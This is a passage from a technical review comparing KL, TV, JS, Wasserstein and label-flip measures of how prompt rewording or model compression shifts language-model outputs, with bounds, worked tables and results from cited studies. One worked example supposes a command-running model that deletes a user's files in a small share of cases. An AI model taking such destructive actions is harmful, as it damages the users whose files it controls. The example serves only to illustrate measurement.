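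Li, Chen and colleagues raise much the same objections to MMD as to Wasserstein distance. The researcher has to choose a kernel, a representation of the tokens and a bandwidth, and the result has no direct connection to likelihood or entropy. But MMD is easy to estimate when the probabilities are unavailable. The researcher samples a batch of responses to each prompt, then computes the average similarity within each batch and between the two batches. The estimate of the squared MMD is the sum of the two within-batch averages minus twice the between-batch average.

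## When do the distances disagree about the same change?

All of these distances are zero when a perturbation leaves the output distribution unchanged. When the distribution does change, they grow at different rates and weight common and rare outputs differently. Known inequalities limit how much the distances can differ, but the limits are loose, and two distances can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders.

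### Small changes

Suppose a perturbation adds $\Delta_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, and the temperature is 1. The new probability of a token is its old probability times $e^{\Delta_v}$, divided by a constant that makes the total one. Putting this into the formula for KL, with the original prompt first, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\Delta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta] \approx \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

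Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ are the mean and variance of the shift, weighted by the original probabilities. The equality is exact. For small shifts, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm. The terms proportional to $\Delta$ cancel, leaving half the variance. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is correspondingly zero.

KL therefore grows with the square of the shift. Felicio gives the intuition: KL is at its lowest when nothing has changed, so it has to start out flat. TV has no such flat start. To first order, each token's probability changes by $p(v)(\Delta_v - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta])$, so

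$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big|\Delta - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]\big|$$

which is proportional to the shift.

JS compares each distribution with their midpoint, which is about half as far away as the other distribution. Halving the shift quarters the KL, so JS is about a quarter of KL. Sason (2018) generalizes this result in *On f-Divergences*. An f-divergence is an average of a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio $t$ between two distributions. As the largest ratio approaches 1, the ratio of two f-divergences approaches the ratio of their functions' second derivatives at $t=1$. That derivative is 1 for KL in either order and 1/4 for JS. TV is also an f-divergence, but the result doesn't cover it because its function, $|t-1|/2$, has a corner at $t=1$ and so no second derivative there.

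The pattern is easy to see for two answers that start at 50% each, when a perturbation raises the logit of one of them:

| Rise in the logit | TV | KL, original prompt first | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 |
| 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.0199 | 0.0049 |

Doubling the shift roughly doubles TV and quadruples KL and JS. If two studies measure the same two rewordings, the one using KL might report that the first rewording matters four times as much as the second, while the one using TV reports that it matters twice as much.

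These approximations hold roughly even when the change is not small. In the nursing question, the gap between the two answers' logits moved by 1.9. Half the variance gives a KL of 0.34 nats, compared with the actual 0.41, and JS, at 0.10, is still about a quarter of KL. Felicio tested a quadratic prediction of this kind by adding random noise to models' weights while keeping the inputs unchanged. Measured KL stayed within 15% of the prediction up to 0.25 nats and was typically 1.4 times the prediction above 2 nats.

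### When the rankings have to match

Distances that grow at different rates can still rank perturbations the same way. This happens when a question has two possible answers and every perturbation shifts the same original distribution in the same direction. The further the probability moves, the larger TV, JS and KL (in either order) become, and a label that has flipped stays flipped. All the measures therefore rank the perturbations alike, except for ties, which are common with label flips.

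Two perturbations that push in opposite directions are enough to break the agreement. Suppose answer A starts at 90%.

| New probability of A | TV | KL, original prompt first | KL, changed prompt first | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.020 |

TV and KL with the changed prompt first are larger for the fall to 75% than for the rise to 99%. KL with the original prompt first is twice as large for the rise, because the other answer drops to a tenth of its former probability. JS is also slightly larger for the rise. The two KL results are a small example of the problem Li and colleagues raised, that swapping KL's arguments can reverse a ranking.

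Different starting points cause disagreement even when the changes are tiny. If one of two answers has probability $p$, the approximations above combine into

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

For the same small TV, KL is about 25 times larger when the answer's probability starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%. In a comparison of sensitivity across questions, KL therefore gives relatively larger values than TV for questions where the model was already nearly certain.

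### How far apart the distances can get

Pinsker's inequality sets a minimum for KL at any given TV, and it holds for both orders of KL:

$$2\,\mathrm{TV}^2 \leq \mathrm{KL}$$

Equivalently, TV is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a reader can use a published KL to limit how much the probability of any event can have changed. In the nursing question, KL is 0.41, so TV can't exceed 0.45, and its actual value is 0.44. The limit is close to the actual value because the original answers were not far from even. At $p=1/2$, the approximation of KL for small changes is exactly $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, which puts TV at the limit.

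For large changes, Pinsker's inequality stops being useful. TV never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2 nats, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which the same paper states, works for any finite KL:

$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

At 2 nats it limits TV to 0.93. For the nursing question it gives 0.58, which is looser than the other limit, so it is best to compute both and use the smaller.

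TV places no general upper limit on KL, which can be infinite even when TV is tiny. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) derives an upper limit by also restricting the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities. For example, if every output's probability changes by at most a factor of two, KL is at most 0.69 times TV. Researchers can check this condition when they have the full next-token distributions, but rare tokens will often violate it.

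JS has limits on both sides:

$$\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2 \leq \mathrm{JS} \leq \mathrm{TV}\,\ln 2$$

The lower limit follows from Pinsker's inequality. The TV between each distribution and the midpoint is $\mathrm{TV}/2$, so the distribution's KL to the midpoint is at least $2(\mathrm{TV}/2)^2$. *DISCO* (2025) proves both limits for any number of distributions. For two distributions, with values in nats, its result reduces to the formula above. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits the upper limit to Jianhua Lin.

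JS reaches the upper limit when every probability that changes either falls to zero or rises from zero. It comes close to the lower limit when a small amount of probability moves between two common outputs. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the exact minimum, which is slightly above $\mathrm{TV}^2/2$, and shows that some pairs of distributions reach it. At a TV of 0.05, JS can be anywhere from 0.00125 to 0.035 nats, a 28-fold range.

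For Wasserstein distance, the limits depend on the ground metric. Gibbs and Su show that with a finite number of outputs,

$$c_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV} \leq W \leq c_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

where $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest costs between two different outputs. In the film example, costs ran from 1 to 4 points, so a TV of 0.3 allowed any Wasserstein distance from 0.3 to 1.2. The two perturbations came out at 0.3 and 0.9. If some pairs of outputs have a cost near zero, as paraphrases might under an embedding metric, the lower limit is of little use, and TV can be large while Wasserstein distance is close to zero.

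### How much change a label flip requires

A label flip depends on which output is most probable, so these inequalities don't cover it. Felicio proves that a flip requires a TV of at least half the original margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most probable outputs.

To see why, let $a$ be the original top output and $b$ the new one. Since $b$ is now on top, $q(b) \geq q(a)$. The margin $\delta$ is no larger than the original gap between $a$ and $b$, so

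$$\delta \leq p(a)-p(b) \leq \big[p(a)-q(a)\big] + \big[q(b)-p(b)\big] \leq 2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

The first bracket is how much probability $a$ lost, and the second is how much $b$ gained. Neither can exceed TV, which is the total probability that moved. Felicio uses the result for models with compressed weights, but the proof involves only two distributions, so it also holds for a changed prompt.

No stronger general guarantee is possible, because moving slightly more than half the margin from the top output to the runner-up always produces a flip, as Li and colleagues also show. A shift of the same size between two other outputs usually leaves the top output unchanged.

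Combining this result with Pinsker's inequality and the lower limit on JS gives minimum values for all three distances. A flip requires

$$\mathrm{TV} \geq \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \geq \frac{\delta^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{JS} \geq \frac{\delta^2}{8}$$

The original margin in the nursing question was 0.48, so a flip needed a TV of at least 0.24, a KL of at least 0.115 nats and a JS of at least 0.029 nats. The gender swap exceeded all three minimums. Someone who knows the original margin and finds a distance below its minimum can rule out a flip without seeing the new distribution.

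A TV above the minimum needed to change the top token does not guarantee that it changes. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.02 and 98 others 0.01 each. A perturbation leaves the first token alone and moves the rest of the probability to 98 different tokens, again 0.01 each. TV is 0.98, but the top token is the same. TV can't get this high without a flip when there are few possible answers. With $K$ answers, the top one has a probability of at least $1/K$, so if the same answer is on top before and after, the two distributions share at least that much probability and TV is at most $1-1/K$. A TV above 0.5 therefore always means a flip on a two-answer question, while on a four-option test TV can reach 0.75 without one.

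### A flip from two points and none from 48

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses two insertions to show the weakness of label flips described earlier. The paper criticizes a test that counted an inserted word as relevant only if it changed the model's top answer. If there are only two possible answers, the measures give the following values.

| Probability of the answer | Label flip | TV | JS | KL, original prompt first | KL, changed prompt first |
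|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 1% to 49% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 1.57 |

TV, JS and KL all rank the second insertion far above the first. Only the label flip reverses the order, because the margins differed. In the first case the margin was 0.02, so a TV of 0.01 was enough to flip the label. In the second it was 0.98, and the TV of 0.48 was just below the 0.49 required.

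Siegel and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's explanations mention the words that influenced it most, so they needed to measure each word's influence. They chose TV over KL because TV is symmetric and gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the chosen label. JS or KL would also have corrected the ranking in this pair.

Label flips are still the right measure for some users. If a company's software sends each customer message to the department with the highest probability, the change from 49% to 51% sends a message to a different department, but not the change from 1% to 49%. Software that samples its answers would behave very differently after the change from 1% to 49%. Even a company that always takes the top answer has some reason to care about that change, because the margin falls from 0.98 to 0.02 and almost any further edit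 to the message could then produce a flip.

### The same TV in the tail and at the top

Li and colleagues objected to TV using an example with token probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05, in which the second token gains 0.05 from either the first token or the third. TV is 0.05 in both cases, even though the second token becomes the most likely one only when it gains from the first. JS and KL do worse than TV on this example because they give a larger distance to the change that leaves the most likely token the same.

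| Token that loses 0.05 | Label flip | TV | JS | KL, original prompt first | KL, changed prompt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 0.05 | 0.018 | infinite | 0.053 |
| First | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |

KL, in either direction, is far larger for the change that keeps the same top token. Someone who used JS or KL to find the perturbation that changes the greedy output would therefore pick the wrong one, while TV is the same for both.

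A TV of 0.05 limits how small or large the JS can be, and these limits show how extreme the example is. The flip has a JS only about 5% above the minimum, because it moves probability between two common tokens. The loss of the third token has a JS of about half the maximum.

KL is infinite only if the third token's probability falls to exactly zero. If it falls to 0.001 instead, with the rest going to the second token, KL with the original prompt first is 0.15 nats. If it falls to one in a million, KL is 0.49 nats. Both values are far above the flip's 0.0053, and most of the difference between them comes from an already improbable token becoming even less probable.

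Li and colleagues also argue that the example matters for sampling, but their own formula contradicts their reason, which is that the log-odds between two tokens change greatly only when probability moves between the leading candidates. When the first token loses 0.05 to the second, the log-odds between them change by 0.21, but when the third token loses all of its 0.05, its log-odds against the second fall without limit.

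The larger KL reflects a real difference between the two changes. A single appearance of the third token would prove that a response came from the original prompt, while no single token could prove it after the flip. This matters to someone trying to infer which prompt the model received. For someone who cares about the greedy output, the margin between the top two tokens is more informative. When the third token loses probability, the margin falls by more than half, from 0.09 to 0.04, so the change in the tail is not entirely harmless. When the first token loses probability, it ends up 0.01 behind the second, and the greedy output changes.

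JS may still be a good choice for the task Li and colleagues had in mind. In their experiments, it identified the sentences behind a response better than TV did, but the example doesn't explain why.

### A rare action and an even choice

Perturbations can also change the probabilities of a rare output and a common one by about the same amount. Suppose a model that runs commands on a computer deletes a user's files in 0.01% of cases, and rewording the instruction raises this to 1%. On another task, a rewording raises the probability of one of two harmless answers from 50% to 51%.

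| Probability of the output | TV | JS | KL, original prompt first | KL, changed prompt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0032 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

TV is slightly larger for the harmless change. In 10,000 responses, the harmless answer would rise from 5,000 to 5,100 and deletions from 1 to 100. TV depends only on the size of these increases, 100 and 99. But KL with the changed prompt first is about 180 times larger for the deletions, because they have become 100 times as likely.

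The approximations for small changes fail here, even though TV is only 0.01. Sason's result requires every probability ratio to be close to 1, and the ratio for deletions is 100. Half the variance of the logit shift would give a KL of 0.001 nats with the original prompt first, about a ninth of the true value. Pinsker's inequality is also loose. With a KL of 0.036, it gives an upper bound of 0.13 on TV, which is 14 times the actual value. For the harmless answer, the same calculation gives 0.01, which is almost exact. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, makes the related point that, when probabilities are estimated from samples and the observed frequency is small, bounds based directly on KL are much tighter than bounds that go through Pinsker's inequality.

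KL ranks changes by how few responses an auditor needs to detect them. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats of evidence. The deletions provide 0.036 nats per response, so the auditor needs about 83 responses on average, compared with about 15,000 for the harmless answer, which provides 0.0002 nats per response. These counts assume that the auditor knows both distributions, but they show why the deletions are so much easier to detect even though TV is the same for both changes.

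Someone who wants to know how many responses will change needs TV, and a tie is the correct result for that purpose. Neither measure is reliable for limiting damage. KL was larger for the deletions because they were rare, not because they were harmful. A rare spelling of a harmless answer that rose from 0.01% to 1% would have the same KL. If the harmless answer had moved from 50% to 65%, its KL would have been 0.046 nats, which is higher than the KL for the deletions.

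Wasserstein distance can account for harm if the researcher builds it into the ground metric. With a ground distance of 1 between two harmless outputs and 100 between a harmless output and a deletion, the Wasserstein distances are 0.01 and 0.99. The ordering now matches the damage, but this depends on the researcher's choice of 100.

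## What happens when a distance is averaged over tokens or prompts?

Published results usually average the distance over many tokens or prompts, which creates another difference between the measures. KL and JS grow with the square of a small shift in the logits, so a few large shifts count for much more in an average of KL than in an average of TV.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and at each position the original prompt gives two tokens a 50% probability each. One perturbation shifts these probabilities to about 57% and 43% at every position. Another shifts them to about 96.5% and 3.5% at a single position and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

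| Perturbation | KL at each changed position | Mean KL | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 positions change slightly | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats | 0.070 |
| One position changes a lot | 1 nat | 0.01 nats | 0.005 |

Mean KL is the same for both changes, but mean TV is 15 times larger for the one that affects every position. If sampled tokens are paired so that as many as possible match, about seven differ under that change and fewer than one under the other. The change at a single position can flip at most one token, while the change at every position, with a KL of 0.01 nats at each, can flip any token whose margin is below about 0.14.

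### Flips in compressed models

The best evidence on averaging comes from compressing models, which changes their weights rather than the prompts. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression often changed a model's accuracy by no more than two points while 5% or more of its answers switched between right and wrong, because the switches in the two directions nearly canceled. They called these switches flips. They didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, and including those would have raised their MMLU figures by 43%. Wrong answers changed more easily because they had smaller margins. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, and one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of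 the wrong ones. On MMLU, mean KL ranked the compressed models almost exactly as flips did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Felicio then asked how many flips, or changes in the most probable next token, a given divergence implies. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, made in nine ways that include quantization, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio scored each copy against its original under teacher forcing on up to five collections of text, including math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, MMLU questions and Wikipedia articles.

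The flip rate was close to mean TV. The ratio of flip rate to mean TV had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean TV of 0.04 therefore meant that about 4% of the top tokens had changed. This match is an empirical finding about compression, because the rule that a flip needs a TV of at least half the margin would have allowed far more flips.

The flip rate also rose with the square root of mean KL, but the ratio of the flip rate to that square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens would flip. Felicio then took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often a measure was smaller for the copy with more flips.

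| Copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and text | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore reliable for ranking compression methods within one experiment, but less so for comparing numbers from two papers. The high correlation on MMLU fits this, since it came from a single benchmark.

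The square root also affects how large an improvement looks. Some Gemma 3 models had extra training to prepare them for 4-bit storage. Compared with ordinary 4-bit compression, their KL from the original was 29% to 57% as high, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high.

### The Jensen factor

Felicio traces most of the variation in KL's conversion factor to the order of two operations. Reports average KL over positions, and a reader who wants to estimate flips then takes the square root. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The Jensen factor is the ratio of the two:

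$$J = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the KL at position $t$. $J$ is 1 when every position has the same KL and falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer positions. In the 100-token example, $J$ is 1 for the perturbation that changes every position and 0.1 for the one that changes a single position.

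With a bar for the average over positions, the conversion factor splits exactly into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}} = \frac{\text{flip rate}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}} \times \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}} \times J$$

The middle part hardly varied, from 0.44 to 0.51, while $J$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.82 and accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor on a log scale. $J$ was 0.38 on GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text, where uncertainty is spread more evenly.

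Taking the square root at each position before averaging avoids the problem, but papers rarely report that number, and readers can't recover it from a mean. Replacing KL with JS doesn't help. Across models and texts, the ratio of flips to the square root of mean JS varied by a factor of 3.6, nearly as much as the 4.0 for KL. For TV, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.33.

Flips and TV rise together in text with many close calls. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift in the logits moves a lot of probability between them and can also change which is on top. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) kept the weights and prompts fixed but had a small Qwen model process text sequences in batches of 32 instead of one at a time, which slightly alters the numerical results. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, all of them among the 4.3% with the smallest gap between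 the top two logits. The flip rate was 0.19% overall but 4.4% within that group, so a text with more close calls would have produced a higher average.

### Predictions on code and on new models

Most of these results came from data that Felicio had already explored, so Felicio also registered predictions before generating new data. One test used Python programs written by eight of the same models. The ratio of flips to TV was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, well inside the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29, though that range was wide enough to make this an easy test. Flips also still scaled roughly with the square root of KL.

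The predictions about the size of KL's conversion factor did badly. Estimates based on $J$ missed by more than the allowed 15% in five of the eight models, and the middle part of the decomposition left its expected range in four. Felicio had also predicted that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve relating KL to flips, but this failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. The test was unusually strict, and only 38% of the original model and text combinations would have passed it. The prediction failed because two pruning methods spread their divergence more evenly over the tokens of a program than other methods did, so the curve predicted too few flips from their KL. $J$ can therefore differ between perturbations of the same model on the same text.

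The other registered test used three new models and included copies compressed with real deployment software. Of 38 such copies, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. On code, however, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used each model's results on one kind of text to predict its flips on another. The median error was 10% to 16% with TV and 34% to 53% with KL.

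Felicio also tested TV on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a smaller or compressed model propose tokens that the main model then accepts or rejects. TV measured under teacher forcing predicted the acceptance rate under greedy decoding with mean errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. The mean errors for KL were 2.5% to 5.1% on math and about 18% to 22% on code.

The near match between flips and TV also requires that both come from the same distributions. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured TV on the first token after the prompt but counted changes in correctness by comparing the likelihoods of complete answer options. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, one 4-bit method produced a TV of 0.56 for Teuken 7B and 0.03 for Mistral 7B, yet the shares of answers that switched between right and wrong were similar, at 4.8% and 4.1%.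 The distribution over the first token can change without changing which answer option has the higher likelihood, so these results don't contradict Felicio.

### Does this apply to changed prompts?

The algebra applies whether compression or a reworded prompt caused the divergence. Jensen's inequality holds for any list of numbers and the decomposition is an identity, so in both cases mean KL will depend on how evenly the divergence is spread.

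The near-unit ratio of flips to TV is untested for prompts, and it may not hold. Felicio's explanation assumes that a perturbation shifts the logits roughly like random noise. Compression fits that assumption, since it reduced the margin in 50.4% of close calls. But researchers often choose a prompt perturbation because it should push the model in a particular direction. For example, a misleading hint might lower the probability of the right answer on every two-answer question. If the probability falls from 90% to 60%, the mean TV is 0.30 and no answers flip. If it falls from 52% to 48%, the mean TV is only 0.04, but every answer flips. A harmless rewording may behave more like noise, but a researcher would have to check, as Felicio also advises for fine-tuned models.

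The available evidence from prompts shows that averages of different distances can disagree. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports how much more a perturbation changes a model's answers than a paraphrase does. For Llama 3.1 8B, a perturbation labeled "Uncertain" raised the flip rate over the paraphrase by 12 points on one task and 8 points on another. But the excess KL was larger on the second task (0.22, versus 0.09 on the first), and so was the excess JS.

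### Equal divergence and unequal accuracy

Even an accurate count of flips doesn't show whether they matter. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B in two ways that gave the same mean KL on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) explain such cases in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. The change in a benchmark score is the number of answers that became right minus the number that became wrong, divided by the number of questions. A distance can track the sum of those two numbers without tracking their difference. This holds for any two sets of answers, including answers to two versions of a prompt.

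Across 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, but KL still tracked the number of answers that switched between right and wrong, with correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral.

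The groups had only 17 and 16 versions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship between KL and quality. Nikolić and colleagues also set the boundary of each group partly by where the correlation stopped being significant, which is somewhat circular. They repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circularity, but selecting versions with similar scores tends to weaken any correlation with the score. The accounting argument is more convincing than the exact correlations.

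The position of the changes within a response also matters. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, so again the weights differed. In one version, JS was near zero at more than 98% of token positions. The team then had the original model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, but took the next token from the trained version wherever JS exceeded a threshold. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained version's level. In the reverse test, inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens lowered the trained version's accuracy to roughly 8%.

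Averaging TV instead of KL would not have revealed this, because the distributions barely differed at 98% of positions and either average would be small. The changed tokens mattered because the model then continued from them, an effect that teacher forcing leaves out. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related objection to treating all positions alike, since an early deviation can affect much more of the later text than a late one. A researcher could give early positions more weight, but the result would then depend on the weights chosen.

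### Whole responses

Comparing distributions over whole responses includes these later effects. KL is convenient here because of the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over whole responses, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the next-token distributions after the first $t-1$ tokens of a response $y$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ as "the expected sum of token-level KLs". The expectation is over responses sampled from $P$. A sum over one greedy response can miss a large divergence that follows a less likely opening.

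TV doesn't add up this way. Suppose each token is independently one of two kinds, and a perturbation raises the probability of one kind from 0.50 to 0.55.

| Tokens in the response | KL, original prompt first | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 nats | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.10 nats | 0.18 |
| 200 | 1.0 nats | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 10 nats | 0.97 |

Someone who knew both distributions could name the prompt correctly about 98% of the time from 2,000 tokens. Yet the only difference is that one kind of token makes up 55% of the response instead of 50%, which a reader might not notice.

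Once TV is close to 1, it also stops being useful for distinguishing between perturbations. If the probability rose to 0.60 instead of 0.55, KL over 2,000 tokens would be 41 nats instead of 10, but TV would only rise from 0.97 to nearly 1. JS levels off too, at ln 2. One solution is to compare only the part of the response that matters, such as the final answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping outputs this way can never increase TV or JS, and it may reduce them to zero if the perturbation changes only the wording.

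In the opening example, both perturbations have a total KL of 1 nat over the 100 tokens. If the tokens are independent, the TV between whole responses is 0.52 when every position changes slightly and 0.46 when one position changes a lot. The two perturbations are therefore about equally easy to detect from a complete response, even though their mean TV per token differs by a factor of 15. Mean KL was misleading about how many tokens changed, but it was a good guide to how much the whole response reveals about the prompt.

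Adding up the token KLs can also give a tighter limit on whole-response TV than adding up the token TVs. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives both limits for a model whose probabilities differ slightly between the software that generates text and the software that trains it. In the paper's example, a response has 4,096 tokens and KL is at most 0.0001 nats at each. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is then at most 0.007 per token, which adds up to a limit of 29 and is useless because TV can't exceed 1. The total KL is at most 0.41 nats, so by the same inequality whole-response TV is at most 0.45.

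Since total KL grows with length, researchers usually divide it by the number of tokens. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, divide by bytes instead, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. They estimate KL from the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 fixed texts. Models trained from different random starting points differed by about 0.1 bits per byte, and fine-tuning changed a model by a median of 0.40. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so even 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits over a text of average length.

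### Means, tails and worst cases

The order of averaging can also change a result. Suppose a 10-token response has a mean KL of 0.10 nats per token and a 190-token response has a mean of 0.01. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.055. Pooling all 200 tokens gives 0.0145, because 190 of them come from the long response. Dutta and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each answer option, then over options, then over questions, which gives every question equal weight. That seems the better default for measuring how sensitive a model is to a typical prompt.

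Averaging the distributions before comparing them is riskier. If a perturbation raises the probability of "yes" by 0.2 on one question and lowers it by 0.2 on another, the averaged distribution is the same before and after the perturbation, so TV is zero even though it is 0.2 on each question.

A minority of tokens can also determine which setting gives the lowest average KL. *TempQuant* (2026) looks for the single temperature that brings a compressed model closest to its original. The best temperature was between 1.09 and 1.22 with the original first in KL and between 0.15 and 0.20 with the compressed model first, although the second search could also discard improbable tokens. The two orders usually gave the same direction of temperature change on tokens whose top choice survived compression. They differed mainly on tokens whose top choice changed, where a low temperature makes the compressed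 model more certain of the wrong token.

A small mean distance does not rule out a severe change in a rare case. Li, Liu and colleagues prove this for KL with a context that occurs with probability $p$ and has a KL of 1, while every other context has a KL of 0. The expected total is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small while the worst case stays at 1. Similarly, if a perturbation has a TV of 0.9 on one prompt in 1,000 and no effect on the rest, the mean TV across prompts is only 0.0009.

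A study can show such cases by reporting the distribution of per-prompt distances, for example the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the share of prompts above some threshold. If it also reports the maximum, and the distances come from sampled answers, the maximum needs its own noise floor, computed as the maximum over the same number of unchanged prompts. The noise floor for the nursing question was about 0.05 with 100 answers per version, but over 1,000 similar questions the largest difference would be about 0.2 even if the perturbation did nothing.

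Percentiles and per-prompt values still can't show whether a change was an improvement. Nikolić and colleagues replaced mean KL with the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile over tokens, and none ranked the near-original versions by quality. They also computed KL separately for each programming problem in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. For five compressed versions of Qwen, KL was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a version failed than on those it solved. When exactly one of two versions solved a problem, that version had the lower KL in only 42% to 49% of cases.

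## How does the choice affect findings about robustness to prompt wording?

To study prompt wording, researchers start with several prompts that ask for the same thing. Some change only the template around a question, for example by labeling the options with numbers instead of letters, while others reword the question itself. Both groups run the model on every version and combine the differences in its outputs into a sensitivity score.

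If the versions of a prompt differ in meaning, the score will count sensible reactions as fragility. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions, discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and checked the meaning of the rest with two automatic tests. Two studies that reword by different amounts will also get different scores, even if they use the same distance. In *Compared to What?*, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical triage question in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%.

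### Scores that compare answers

Output consistency, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer under every version of the prompt, falls as researchers add versions. If each of 12 rewordings independently changed the answer 5% of the time, 46% of questions would have at least one change. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests medical models that read images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the yes-or-no answer. On 500 questions, it also computed the share of all pairs of paraphrases that disagreed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

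PromptSensiScore, which Jingming Zhuo and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares how well the model does under each pair of prompts. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply it to right and wrong answers. For a question with $m$ versions, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|Y_i - Y_j|$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the answer to version $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. If a model is right on six of 12 versions, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree and the score is 0.55. A change from one wrong answer to another adds nothing. *POSIX* (2024) objects to accuracy-based measures for this reason, because they can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time.

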